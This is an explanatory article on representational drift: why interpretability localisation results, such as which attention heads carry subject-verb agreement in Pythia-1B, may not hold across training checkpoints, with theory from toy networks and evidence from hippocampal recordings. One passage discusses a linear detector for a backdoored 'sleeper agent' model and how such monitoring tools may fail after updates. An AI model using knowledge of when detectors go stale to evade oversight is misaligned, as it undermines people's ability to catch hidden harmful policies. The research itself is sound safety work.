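# Solution multiplicity and representational drift: why interpretability findings may not persist across training checkpoints

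## What a localisation result claims and how it can go out of date

Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks for the parts that produce a particular behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is subject-verb agreement, such as using "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked this behaviour through the training of Pythia-1B, an open language model from EleutherAI. The model got agreement right within the first 2% of training, when two attention heads in layer 15 were almost entirely responsible for carrying the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb's position. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important one, and it remained so until the end of training.

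A localisation result claims that named components carry a named behaviour in a given set of weights. It is easy to forget that the claim is limited to those weights. A researcher who had looked at the early weights and written "head 7 of layer 15 carries agreement" would have been right about those weights but mostly wrong about the finished model. They would have had little warning from the model's accuracy on agreement, which was 99% early and 95% at the end.

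### Weights, checkpoints and components

A neural network is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in them. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the data. Each adjustment is a training step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

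Much of the research on this subject uses the Pythia models because EleutherAI released so many of their checkpoints. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens of text. The small Pythia-160m, which has 162 million weights, also has nine extra training runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares all ten runs, which differ only in the random seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the data.

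A behaviour has converged when further training no longer changes how well the network performs it. This can happen long before training ends. Agreement in Pythia-1B converged at around step 2,000. Training then continued for about 141,000 more steps, each of which changed the weights to reduce the loss on the next batch of text.

When a network processes an input, every part of it computes numbers, its activations. The smallest part is the neuron, which adds up its inputs with certain weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number. In networks for images, a convolutional channel is the output of one small filter that slides over the whole picture and responds wherever its pattern occurs. Language models today are mostly transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block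 of neurons (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. All of them add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out a rescaling step, as

residual stream after layer L = input embedding + sum over layers 1 to L of (attention output + MLP output)

Each head's output is one term in a sum, so a researcher can remove or replace it and let the rest of the computation run, which makes localisation practical. A "component" is any part that can be removed or replaced separately in this way, whether a neuron, a head, a channel, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many activations). Directions matter because many concepts are not represented by any single neuron.

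A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A circuit for subject-verb agreement must at least register the subject's number, move this information to the verb's position, and raise the probability of the correct verb form. The carriers of a behaviour are the components that a stated method identifies as carrying it at a given checkpoint. The definition includes the method because different methods can identify different components in the same weights.

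### Four methods and what each licenses

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the behaviour suffers, the network depends on that component, but the component may not hold the information in question. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first layer's neurons at the subject, the damage was general, so they left that layer out of their circuit. A component may also be in use even if ablating it does no damage, because another one may supply the same information.

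An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", records one head's output, and inserts it into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If the prediction moves from "is" towards "are", the head's output carries the subject's grammatical number and later layers use it, at least on sentences like these. Swapping only the component of an activation along one direction can be misleading, because it can change the output even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, takes this point from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues.

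Both methods need many runs of the model. Gradient-based attribution instead estimates the effects by computing how steeply the output would change with a small change in each activation, then multiplying this slope by the activation or by its difference between two inputs. In one common version, two forward passes and one backward pass score every connection in the network. But the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, so Yao and colleagues treat such scores as a "hypothesis generator" and test the candidates by intervention. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that its attribution scores correlated negatively with the measured effects of interventions near convergence, which is the stage studied by anyone looking for change after a behaviour has settled.

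The last method, the linear probe, does not change the network. It is a simple classifier that uses a layer's activations to predict some property, such as whether the subject is plural. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains this information in an easily decodable form. A standard check is to fit the same probe to random labels and see how accurate it still is. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no further use in the network. A probe measures the readout, which is the information about a variable that can be decoded from a whole layer, whichever components hold it. The readout can therefore stay the same while the components that carry the information change.

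*Position* asks that every causal claim name its assumptions, test at least one of them, and state what happens to the conclusion if they fail. The checkpoint should be among the named assumptions, but it seldom is, presumably because most studies use only one set of weights.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Two numbers express how strongly a component, or a set of them, is tied to a behaviour. The version here follows Yao and colleagues. For a pair of sentences, call the one on which the model runs the base and the one that supplies the swapped activations the source. Let G be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the base sentence's correct verb and that of the other verb, averaged over many pairs. G is positive when the model gets the base sentence right, zero when it has no preference, and negative when it leans towards the source sentence's verb. Then

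necessity = (G on base − G after ablation) / G on base

sufficiency = (G on base − G after interchange) / (G on base − G on source)

Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears with the component. Sufficiency compares swapping the component's activation with swapping the whole sentence.

In an invented example, a model's logit difference G between "is" and "are" is 3.0 on singular sentences, which makes "is" about twenty times as probable as "are", and −3.0 on their plural partners. Replacing head A's output with its average lowers G from 3.0 to 1.2, a loss of 1.8 out of 3.0, so A's necessity is 60%. Replacing it with A's output from the plural sentence instead lowers G from 3.0 to −1.5. This covers 4.5 of the 6.0 between the singular and plural values, so A's sufficiency is 75%.

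Suppose a second head, B, now carries a copy of the same information. Ablating A alone leaves G at 2.4 because B still supplies the information, so the necessity of A is only 20%. Swapping A alone makes the two heads supply conflicting information, so G falls to zero and sufficiency is 50%. The model's accuracy is unchanged. A researcher who relied on ablation would probably remove A from the list of carriers, even though A itself need not have changed. Necessity depends on what the rest of the network can do without the component, so further training can change a component's necessity by changing other parts of the network.

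Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" differently, to mean the share of the behaviour that remains when the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the set. That measure works well for whole circuits but badly for single heads, because a head can only pass on what other components have supplied. Here sufficiency always means the interchange version.

Localisation is a matter of degree in every version of the claim, so researchers have to choose a threshold. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reached 50% on both measures. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything else was corrupted. Two careful studies of the same checkpoint can therefore identify different carriers, and a comparison between checkpoints is meaningful only if the method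 and threshold stay fixed.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to run together three statements:

1. Separately trained networks differ inside, though they perform equally well.
2. One network changes inside as training goes on, though its behaviour stays the same.
3. A finding or tool made on old weights fails on new ones.

Statement 1 is about solution multiplicity, which means that many weight settings can do a task equally well with different internal arrangements. The evidence for it comes from comparing runs with different seeds, which doesn't show whether the arrangement within any single run changes during training. Ten runs could each settle on a different head in the first 2,000 steps and keep it to the end, and their final checkpoints would look the same as if all ten had been changing heads throughout. Establishing statement 2 requires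 comparing checkpoints from a single run.

Some tools can keep working after a model's internals change. When subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13, ablating the old head was no longer much use. A linear probe on the residual stream above both layers might still have worked if the new head wrote the subject's number along roughly the same direction as the old one. The only way to find out is to apply the old probe unchanged to the new weights and compare it with a newly fitted probe.

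A tool can also fail without the kind of change that statement 2 describes. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) may alter the behaviour the tool was built around, and it is then unsurprising if the tool stops working.

A theoretical model in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* illustrates why the second and third statements need not both hold. During training, the hidden weights drift and the output weights keep realigning with them, so the error stays low. If the output weights are frozen and the hidden weights drift at random with no learning signal, performance degrades significantly. The frozen output weights resemble a probe that is fitted once. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen case also removes the learning signal that had kept the hidden weights within bounds, while a model still in training keeps that signal.

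### Representational drift

The name for statement 2, representational drift, comes from neuroscience, where recordings over weeks found that individual neurons in animals change what they respond to while the animals' behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift, for both brains and artificial networks, as a change in how a task is represented that accumulates over time and does not revert to an earlier state, while performance on the task stays the same. The same inputs lead to the same outputs through different activations. In an artificial network, the set of components that carries a behaviour keeps changing.

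The definition of drift excludes changes that come with better or worse performance, which are learning or forgetting. It also excludes activations that move away and later return, which is noise around a fixed arrangement. Two checkpoints are not enough to distinguish this noise from drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues recommend long periods and as many measurements as possible.

Keeping inputs fixed is harder than it looks. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had fourteen adults look at pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks, with some of the pictures repeated. The longer the interval between two sessions, the more the viewers' gaze patterns differed. The same picture therefore gave the eye different input in different sessions, which may explain some apparent drift in the brain. Language model researchers can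 avoid this problem by giving every checkpoint exactly the same prompts. They lose this advantage if the prompts come from live traffic, where the mix of topics and users shifts. This data drift can make a probe fail even when the model's weights haven't changed.

Of the concepts related to drift, learning is the hardest to distinguish from it. *Stability through plasticity*, which models drift mathematically, notes that if drift results from ongoing learning, the same mechanisms underlie both and experiments can hardly separate them. Defining drift task by task helps. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, the same weight update can be learning with respect to arithmetic and drift with respect to agreement. Even so, "without a change in performance" needs a tolerance. Pythia-1B lost about four points of accuracy on agreement between step 2,000 and the end of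 training, so its change of heads counts as drift only if we treat 99% and 95% accuracy as the same behaviour. That seems reasonable when a different head becomes the main carrier, but less so when a head's score changes only slightly.

### Why most studies examine one checkpoint

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a call for a science of training dynamics, that most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra had already criticised the habit of explaining a finished network without regard to how training produced it. She proposed repeating every analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, which she thought would add "very little overhead".

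Repeating a probe or rescoring one known head at other checkpoints takes little compute, but searching again for the heads that carry a behaviour takes far more. *The price of knowing how a network computes* covers four tasks at 56 checkpoints of Pythia-160m, with 144 heads and 1,000 pairs of prompts for each task and checkpoint. That comes to about 32 million single-head exchanges before the search for combinations of heads begins, and Pythia-160m is tiny by current standards. Many developers also publish only the final weights, so outsiders have no earlier checkpoints to compare. When the question is about the finished model, as it often is, one checkpoint is enough.

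A localisation result can go out of date when the model keeps changing. Tigges and colleagues observe that most deployed language models undergo continuous training or additional fine-tuning, while research on their mechanisms mostly studies one snapshot from the end of pretraining. This mismatch does the most harm when people build something on the finding. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger sets off. The detector is a direction computed from a few contrasting prompts, and it separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). That figure applies to the weights on which the researchers computed the direction, and it may not hold after the next update. An edit to a stored fact may also stop working after an update, as may a steering vector,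 which is a direction added to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

One response is to describe mechanisms more abstractly. Biderman and colleagues argue that if different neurons take part at different times, then a claim that one specific neuron detects indirect objects describes the network at the wrong level, and a scientific theory should look for what does not vary. This is persuasive as an aim for science, but it does not help someone who wants to intervene, because an ablation or a steering vector has to act on particular components in particular weights. The alternative for them is to recalibrate the intervention by finding its components, direction or strength again after the weights have changed.

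## Theory: why weights can keep moving after the loss has stopped falling

How often someone has to recalibrate depends on how fast training changes the components that produce a behaviour, and on why those components keep changing after performance has settled. Most of the reasons appear even in a network with four weights.

### A valley with four weights

The network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Unit 1 multiplies the input by a weight u₁ and passes the result on through a second weight v₁. Unit 2 does the same with u₂ and v₂. The task is to copy the input, so the target is x:

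output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) x

loss = ½ (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)²

The loss here is half the squared error at x = 1, and it is zero whenever u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1. At any such setting, let s = u₁v₁ be unit 1's contribution to the output, so that unit 2 contributes 1 − s. Ablating unit 1 lowers the output by s and raises the loss from zero to s²/2. Ablating unit 2 instead raises the loss to (1 − s)²/2.

| Share of unit 1 (s) | Loss, intact | Loss without unit 1 | Loss without unit 2 |
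|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.320 |

At s = 0.9 a researcher would identify unit 1 as the carrier, and at s = 0.2 the same experiment would point to unit 2, though the network copies its input perfectly in both cases. It also does so when s is outside the range from 0 to 1. At s = 3 the two units largely cancel each other, and ablating either one sharply raises the loss, to 4.5 for unit 1 and 2.0 for unit 2.

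The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around a point, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At zero loss it has a simple form here:

H = g gᵀ, with g = (v₁, u₁, v₂, u₂)

The vector g lists how fast the output changes with u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂. A matrix of this form has one non-zero eigenvalue, u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂², and the other three are zero. The loss therefore rises in one direction and is flat in three, so the zero-loss settings form a flat valley, meaning a connected region of weight settings with constant loss. Two of the flat directions only rescale a unit, for example by doubling u₁ and halving v₁, which changes no ablation result. The third changes how much each unit contributes to the output, and only movement along it can make a localisation result go out of date.

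### Why a valley alone does not produce drift

Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights downhill. On the valley floor, where the loss is lowest, the slope is zero, so the weights stay at the first point they reach unless something other than the gradient moves them. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak simulated gradient descent without noise and saw no change after convergence.

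In practice the push usually comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step's gradient on one example or a small batch. It multiplies this gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. The steps are noisy because examples differ, but not all noise moves the share s. Suppose each unit is balanced, with u₁ = v₁ = a and u₂ = v₂ = b. Zero loss then means a² + b² = 1, which is a circle, and s = a². Now add label noise, a fresh random error in the target at every step. If r is the output minus this noisy target, one SGD step gives

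a → a(1 − ηr)

b → b(1 − ηr)

Both units grow or shrink by the same factor, so the point (a, b) moves only along a radius of the circle. A network that starts with a 90/10 split therefore keeps that split throughout training.

Independent noise on each weight, by contrast, can change how the units split the output. If the units start with equal shares and a random kick raises u₁ alone by 10%, they contribute 0.55 and 0.50, so the output is 5% too large. Gradient descent then lowers all four weights until the output is correct again, which leaves shares of about 0.524 and 0.476. The next kick starts from this new split, so many kicks produce a random walk around the circle.

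In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) simulated random walks of this kind in larger two-layer linear networks. The output stayed the same while the hidden activations changed, and the error of a linear decoder fitted to the initial activations soon rose.

### Where valleys come from

Some of the freedom comes from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't change the network's function. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function the same.

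Neither permutation nor rescaling symmetry does much to explain drift. Permutation helps to explain why the same function appears in differently numbered neurons in two training runs, but the permuted copies are separate points in weight space, and a run that moves in small steps does not normally jump between them. Rescaling is continuous, so small steps can produce it, but ablating a rescaled neuron has the same effect as before.

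Redundancy matters more. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, their outgoing weights can change without affecting the output as long as the sum stays the same, as in the four-weight network. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can change its incoming weights without affecting the output, and can later start contributing to it.

The most general source of flat directions is overparameterisation, which means having more weights than the data can determine. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, count these directions for a network with D weights that fits n training examples exactly. Each example imposes one equation, so under a technical condition the solutions form a surface of D − n dimensions. The toy network has four weights and one equation, so it has three flat directions.

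This freedom can be very large. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They changed its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 of the images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

Attention heads have their own continuous symmetry. A head reads information through one matrix and writes it through another, and only the product of the two affects the output. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes the directions inside the head but not the head's output. Such a change would invalidate a claim about one direction within the head, but not a claim about which head carries a behaviour.

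### Paths between trained networks

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, connected the weights of independently trained image classifiers by curves along which the loss stayed low. Separately trained networks were therefore less isolated than they had seemed. According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), this early work showed that a low-error curve can link nearly any two solutions.

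Requiring the path to be straight is a harder test. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight paths typically fail between raw weights but often appear once researchers account for symmetries, for example by matching up the neurons of the two networks. In transformers, matching neurons often leaves a barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allowed a wider class of symmetries and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Some of the differences in weights between training runs therefore come from symmetries and don't affect what the network computes.

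Researchers constructed all these paths between endpoints they already had. The paths show that the low-loss region is connected, but a training run does not have to move through it.

The weights of large models do seem able to change without much effect on performance. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) changed weights along random directions and found a basin within which the models performed almost identically, but outside which they rapidly lost all their capabilities.

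Some regions of the loss landscape that look flat still slope slightly downward. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the lines of equal loss that duplicated neurons create. Small networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) settled on stable stretches of these lines in 10% to 30% of runs. Adding biases removed almost all the stable stretches, leaving channels parallel to the lines in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Inside a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons grow more alike, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. SGD and Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, often ended up in these channels, which look like ordinary minima unless inspected closely.

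A localisation study of these networks could be badly misleading. The two neurons increasingly cancel each other, as in the toy network at s = 3, so ablating either one should do more damage the longer training continues, even though the loss has hardly changed.

### How fast a random walk runs

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived the speed of drift when the only noise is the random choice of examples. Their network has two linear layers. An input x of n numbers becomes a hidden representation h = Ux of p numbers, with p at least as large as n, and the output is Wh. The task is again to copy the input. The loss on one example is

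½ ‖x − WUx‖² + (γ/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

The second term is weight decay, a penalty of strength γ on large weights. The derivation assumes that examples arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution, that the learning rate is small, and that training has reached the valley. It has four steps.

1. Find the valley. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W by WQ and U by Q⁻¹U leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay narrows the choice of Q to rotations and reflections, because other matrices would change the penalty. The whole hidden representation can therefore turn as a rigid body, and every turn redistributes the work among the neurons.

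2. Find the distance from the floor. Weight decay keeps the weights slightly too small for perfect copying, so every example still produces a gradient, of a size proportional to γ. These gradients cancel on average but not at each step. They knock the weights off the floor and the slope brings them back. For inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the mean squared distance is ηγ² in each affected direction.

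3. Find the movement along the floor. On the floor itself, a single example's gradient has no component along the valley. Away from the floor it has one, proportional both to γ and to the distance. The mean squared turn per step is thus proportional to η² (from the step size) times γ² (from the gradient) times ηγ² (from the squared distance), which makes η³γ⁴.

4. Add up the turns. Nothing reverses them, so they accumulate as a random walk. The diffusion rate D of an input's representation is half its mean squared turn per step:

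D = η³γ⁴ (n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

The rate is zero for n = 1, which agrees with the toy network, where noise from the examples never changed the share. With more input dimensions, the representation can rotate.

Doubling the learning rate multiplies the drift rate by 8, and doubling γ multiplies it by about 16. One of the simulations used n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005. If all the inputs are Gaussian, the formula gives a D of about 2 × 10⁻¹² for these settings. At that rate, a representation would take some 220 billion steps to turn by roughly one radian (57 degrees). With n = 3 and both η and γ at 0.1, the same turn would take about 7 million steps. The simulated rates matched the theory closely, but drift from this source alone can be far too slow to notice.

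Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also presented one input with probability α and drew Gaussian inputs the rest of the time. The frequent input's representation drifted more slowly than those of the other inputs. For large n and α = 0.5, their formula gives it a drift rate about 46% of the rate for the other inputs. Each presentation of an input produces a gradient that tends to preserve its representation, and a frequent input is presented more often.

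The exponent of η depends on the noise. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), the diffusion rate is proportional to η² if the noise has a component along the valley when the weights are on the floor, and to η³ if it has one only after the weights have been pushed off the floor.

### Movement towards flatter regions

A random walk has no destination, but noise can also move weights steadily in one direction. The toy network shows how if unit 1 starts out unbalanced. Let u₁ = 2 and v₁ = 0.1, a share of 0.2, and let unit 2 be balanced with a share of 0.8. Under label noise, one SGD step changes the imbalance of unit 1 by

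u₁² − v₁² → (u₁² − v₁²)(1 − η²r²)

The error r enters only as a square, so positive and negative errors both shrink the imbalance, and label noise that averages out to zero still has a steady effect. The sums u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂ change by the same factor at every step, so their ratio stays fixed at 2.1 to 1.79. Once both units are balanced, their shares stop changing and are proportional to the squares of these sums, which gives unit 1 a share of 0.58. Unit 1 was the less important unit and is now the more important one, though the loss stayed close to its minimum throughout.

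This movement is slow. With η = 0.01 and label errors of ±0.5, the imbalance takes about 40,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. An error in the output shrinks by the same proportion in 50 steps or fewer, because the gradient corrects it directly, at a rate proportional to η.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed the general case for networks trained with label noise and squared error. SGD behaves roughly as if the loss had an extra term, the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. This effect is called implicit regularisation because training favours some solutions over others without an explicit term for this in the loss. At zero error the extra term is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, so minimising it moves the weights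 to flatter parts of the valley. In one experiment, they trained a network to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, training settled on a curve of length 5.2. With label noise, the network first reached almost zero error and then, over a much longer period, moved to a simpler curve of length 4.3.

Li, Wang and Arora extended the theory to other kinds of noise and explained the time scale. Noise keeps the weights at a typical distance of √η from the valley floor. If the walls are steeper at one end of the valley, the gradient that returns the weights to the floor also pushes them slightly towards the flatter end, whichever wall they are on. This push is proportional to the squared distance, which is of order η. Each update multiplies it by the step size η, so the weights move along the valley at a speed of order η². Crossing much of the valley therefore takes about 1/η² steps,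 while the initial descent takes about 1/η.

Their results also show that label noise produces only the directed movement, whereas equal, independent noise on all weights produces both a random walk and a pull towards flatter regions. In the balanced toy network the trace is 2 at every share, so label noise cannot move the network anywhere flatter, which is consistent with the 90/10 split staying fixed.

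Directed movement and a random walk can occur in the same network. Ratzon and colleagues describe three overlapping phases, which are fast learning, slow movement towards flat regions, and an undirected random walk once flatness stops improving. In their simulations, the number of active units fell during the second phase. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formula applies to the third.

### Weight decay and other learning

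Weight decay also balances the toy network, at a speed proportional to ηγ that is usually much faster than label noise. For given shares between 0 and 1, the sum of squared weights is smallest when each unit is balanced, and it then equals 2 whatever the shares are. So weight decay removes the freedom to rescale but not the freedom to transfer work. Braun and colleagues proved a similar result for larger two-layer linear networks. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are, and only rotations and reflections of the whole representation remain free. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, weight decay also causes the small copying errors that produce the noise, so there would be no drift with γ = 0.

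The network in this example has a single task, which it has finished learning. A language model in pretraining is still learning other things with the same weights. The 10% kick to u₁ could also come from the gradient of another task that uses unit 1. The correction would again restore the output but only part of the old split. Unlike random noise, the other task's gradient may point the same way for thousands of steps, so the shares can change quickly and by a large amount.

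*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) points out that most models of drift have used a single task. It compares networks that learned tasks in sequence under several learning rules and describes the resulting drift as "structured rather than diffuse".

Input features that a network has learned to ignore can still change how it represents the features it uses. In Pashakhanloo's networks, drift was faster when the ignored part of the input had more dimensions or varied more. Examples that mixed relevant and irrelevant features still produced weight updates, which moved the representation of the relevant features.

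### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different patterns across a series of checkpoints.

| Cause | Pattern after the behaviour has converged | Effect of halving the learning rate on the speed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | Squared change at first grows in proportion to the number of steps; sparsity and flatness show no trend | Diffusion falls to 1/8, or to 1/4 if the noise acts along the valley |
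| Implicit regularisation | Flatness, and often sparsity, changes in one direction and then levels off | Falls to 1/4 |
| Weight decay | Incoming and outgoing weights become balanced, then stay so | Falls to 1/2 |
| Interference from other learning | Changes coincide with progress on other tasks and are largest in shared components | Falls to about 1/2 |

Independent noise on the weights would also produce a random walk, but with a different geometry. In Pashakhanloo's analysis of a one-layer network, such noise causes equal drift in all directions, and the drift keeps increasing with the size of the representation. Drift from the choice of examples generally differs by direction. With MNIST images compressed to 20 numbers each, this drift first increased with the size of the representation, then fell to zero at size 20, where the network no longer had to discard any of the input.

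Another test is to compare common and rare constructions. If the result for frequent inputs also holds for language, the parts of the model that represent a common construction should change more slowly than those that represent a rare one.

The most direct experiment would be to copy one checkpoint several times and continue training each copy on the same mix of data in a different order. A random walk should move the copies in unrelated directions, while implicit regularisation and interference should change them in similar ways. Removing the other tasks from the mix would then help to distinguish regularisation from interference, since it should stop the interference.

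### Which assumptions fail for large transformers

The first problem is that a language model in pretraining has not reached a minimum of the loss. Pythia-160m trains on more than 1,800 tokens per weight, so the count D − n (weights minus data points) gives no reason to expect a surface of exact solutions. Some flat directions remain, because symmetries and redundancy do not depend on fitting the data exactly. Noise also remains, because no model can predict the next token with certainty. Blanc and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that hard-to-fit data might act much like label noise.

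Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also used only one example per step, while a Pythia step averages over millions of tokens. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides both the squared distance from the floor and the variance of the movement along it by B, so by their argument the diffusion rate should fall as 1/B². Their exact formulas hold for linear networks. Pashakhanloo found similar drift in a small nonlinear network, but a transformer doesn't have the same freedom to rotate its representations in every layer.

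Adam changes the direction of drift as well as its speed. It divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so the result depends on the individual weights and not just on the shape of the valley. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that under label noise Adam minimises the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, where SGD minimises the sum of the entries themselves. In the balanced toy network this quantity is

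2(√s + √(1 − s))

It is 2.83 for an even split, 2.53 at s = 0.9, and 2 when one unit does all the computation. SGD with label noise would not change a 90/10 split, but Adam should slowly shift the computation to unit 1. If large models behave this way, some localisation results could become clearer with further training.

The proof has conditions that language-model training does not meet. It leaves out weight decay, and it assumes that Adam's running estimates change about as slowly as the weights move along the valley. This requires 1 − β₂ to be of order η², where η is the learning rate and β₂ controls how long past gradients influence the estimates. Language-model training often uses β₂ = 0.95 and a learning rate below 0.001, which makes 1 − β₂ more than 50,000 times η².

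The theories also assume a small, constant learning rate, whereas pretraining usually lowers it over time. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which large noise tends to move the weights into wide basins and small noise moves them into deeper ones, so the region the weights occupy may change as the rate falls. If the scaling laws still hold approximately, a tenfold cut in the learning rate slows the directed movement by a factor of 100 and the random walk by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but slows interference only about tenfold. A change of carriers late in pretraining would therefore suggest interference from what the model is still learning.

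## Drift in small networks and in animal brains

In a small network, a researcher can switch each of these causes on or off and keep training long after the network has learned its task. Researchers have much less control when they record from animals, but the recordings show how much drift can occur in a system that has to keep working.

### A network that learns a corridor

Ratzon and colleagues simulated an agent that moves up and down a corridor with textured walls, changing its heading slightly. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units was trained to predict the agent's next view from its velocity and current view. Many hidden units came to respond at particular places, much like place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

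At every step, the simulation added a small random number to each weight on top of the gradient update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. Over a far longer period, more and more units fell silent, and the remaining ones became more specific about position. The measure of this was spatial information:

SI = sum over stretches i of pᵢ (rᵢ / r̄) log₂(rᵢ / r̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of time the agent spends in stretch i of the corridor, rᵢ is the unit's average activity there, and r̄ is its average activity overall. A unit that is equally active everywhere scores 0 bits, one active in only half of the corridor scores 1 bit, and one active in a single stretch out of 100 scores 6.6 bits. The units also changed which places they responded to.

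Units fall silent because independent noise on the weights tends to push a network towards flatter regions of the valley, and each silent unit adds flat directions. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, a small random change to its weights usually leaves the output at zero, so the loss does not rise. Ablating a silent unit has no effect, even if the unit was important to the network's computation when the loss first levelled off.

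Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activation functions and learning rules. The learning rules were SGD, Adam, RMSprop, which is related to Adam, and stochastic error descent, which needs no gradient because it changes the weights at random and then moves them along or against that change, depending on whether the loss fell or rose. Nearly all the networks converged quickly and then moved slowly in a consistent direction among low-loss solutions. With Adam, RMSprop and stochastic error descent, activity became sparser even without added noise. With label noise, fewer units fell silent, though the active ones responded to fewer inputs.

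The strength of the noise changed the speed of this process by orders of magnitude but hardly affected the networks' final sparsity. The simulations are therefore good evidence about the cause and direction of the movement, but weak evidence about its speed in other networks.

In *Representational drift helps neural networks find stable and sparse solutions*, Poungtubtim, Brady and Serences (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, to remember a stimulus during a short delay. These networks also became sparser while their performance under the original test conditions stayed the same. After drifting, they performed better with noisier stimuli, internal noise and longer delays, so a harder test would have detected a change in behaviour.

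### The comparison with the hippocampus

Ratzon and colleagues then looked for the same trend in recordings of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, from four laboratories, each with 8 to 12 animals. In three of the datasets, the animals started in a new environment and were recorded over up to 10 or 11 days. In the fourth, the animals had known the environment for three to five days and were recorded for 200 minutes on a single day. In all four, fewer cells were active or responded to a particular place over time, while the average spatial information per cell rose. In the three longer datasets, the number or share of such cells fell by roughly 3% to 5% of its initial level per day, and spatial information rose by 5% to 9%.

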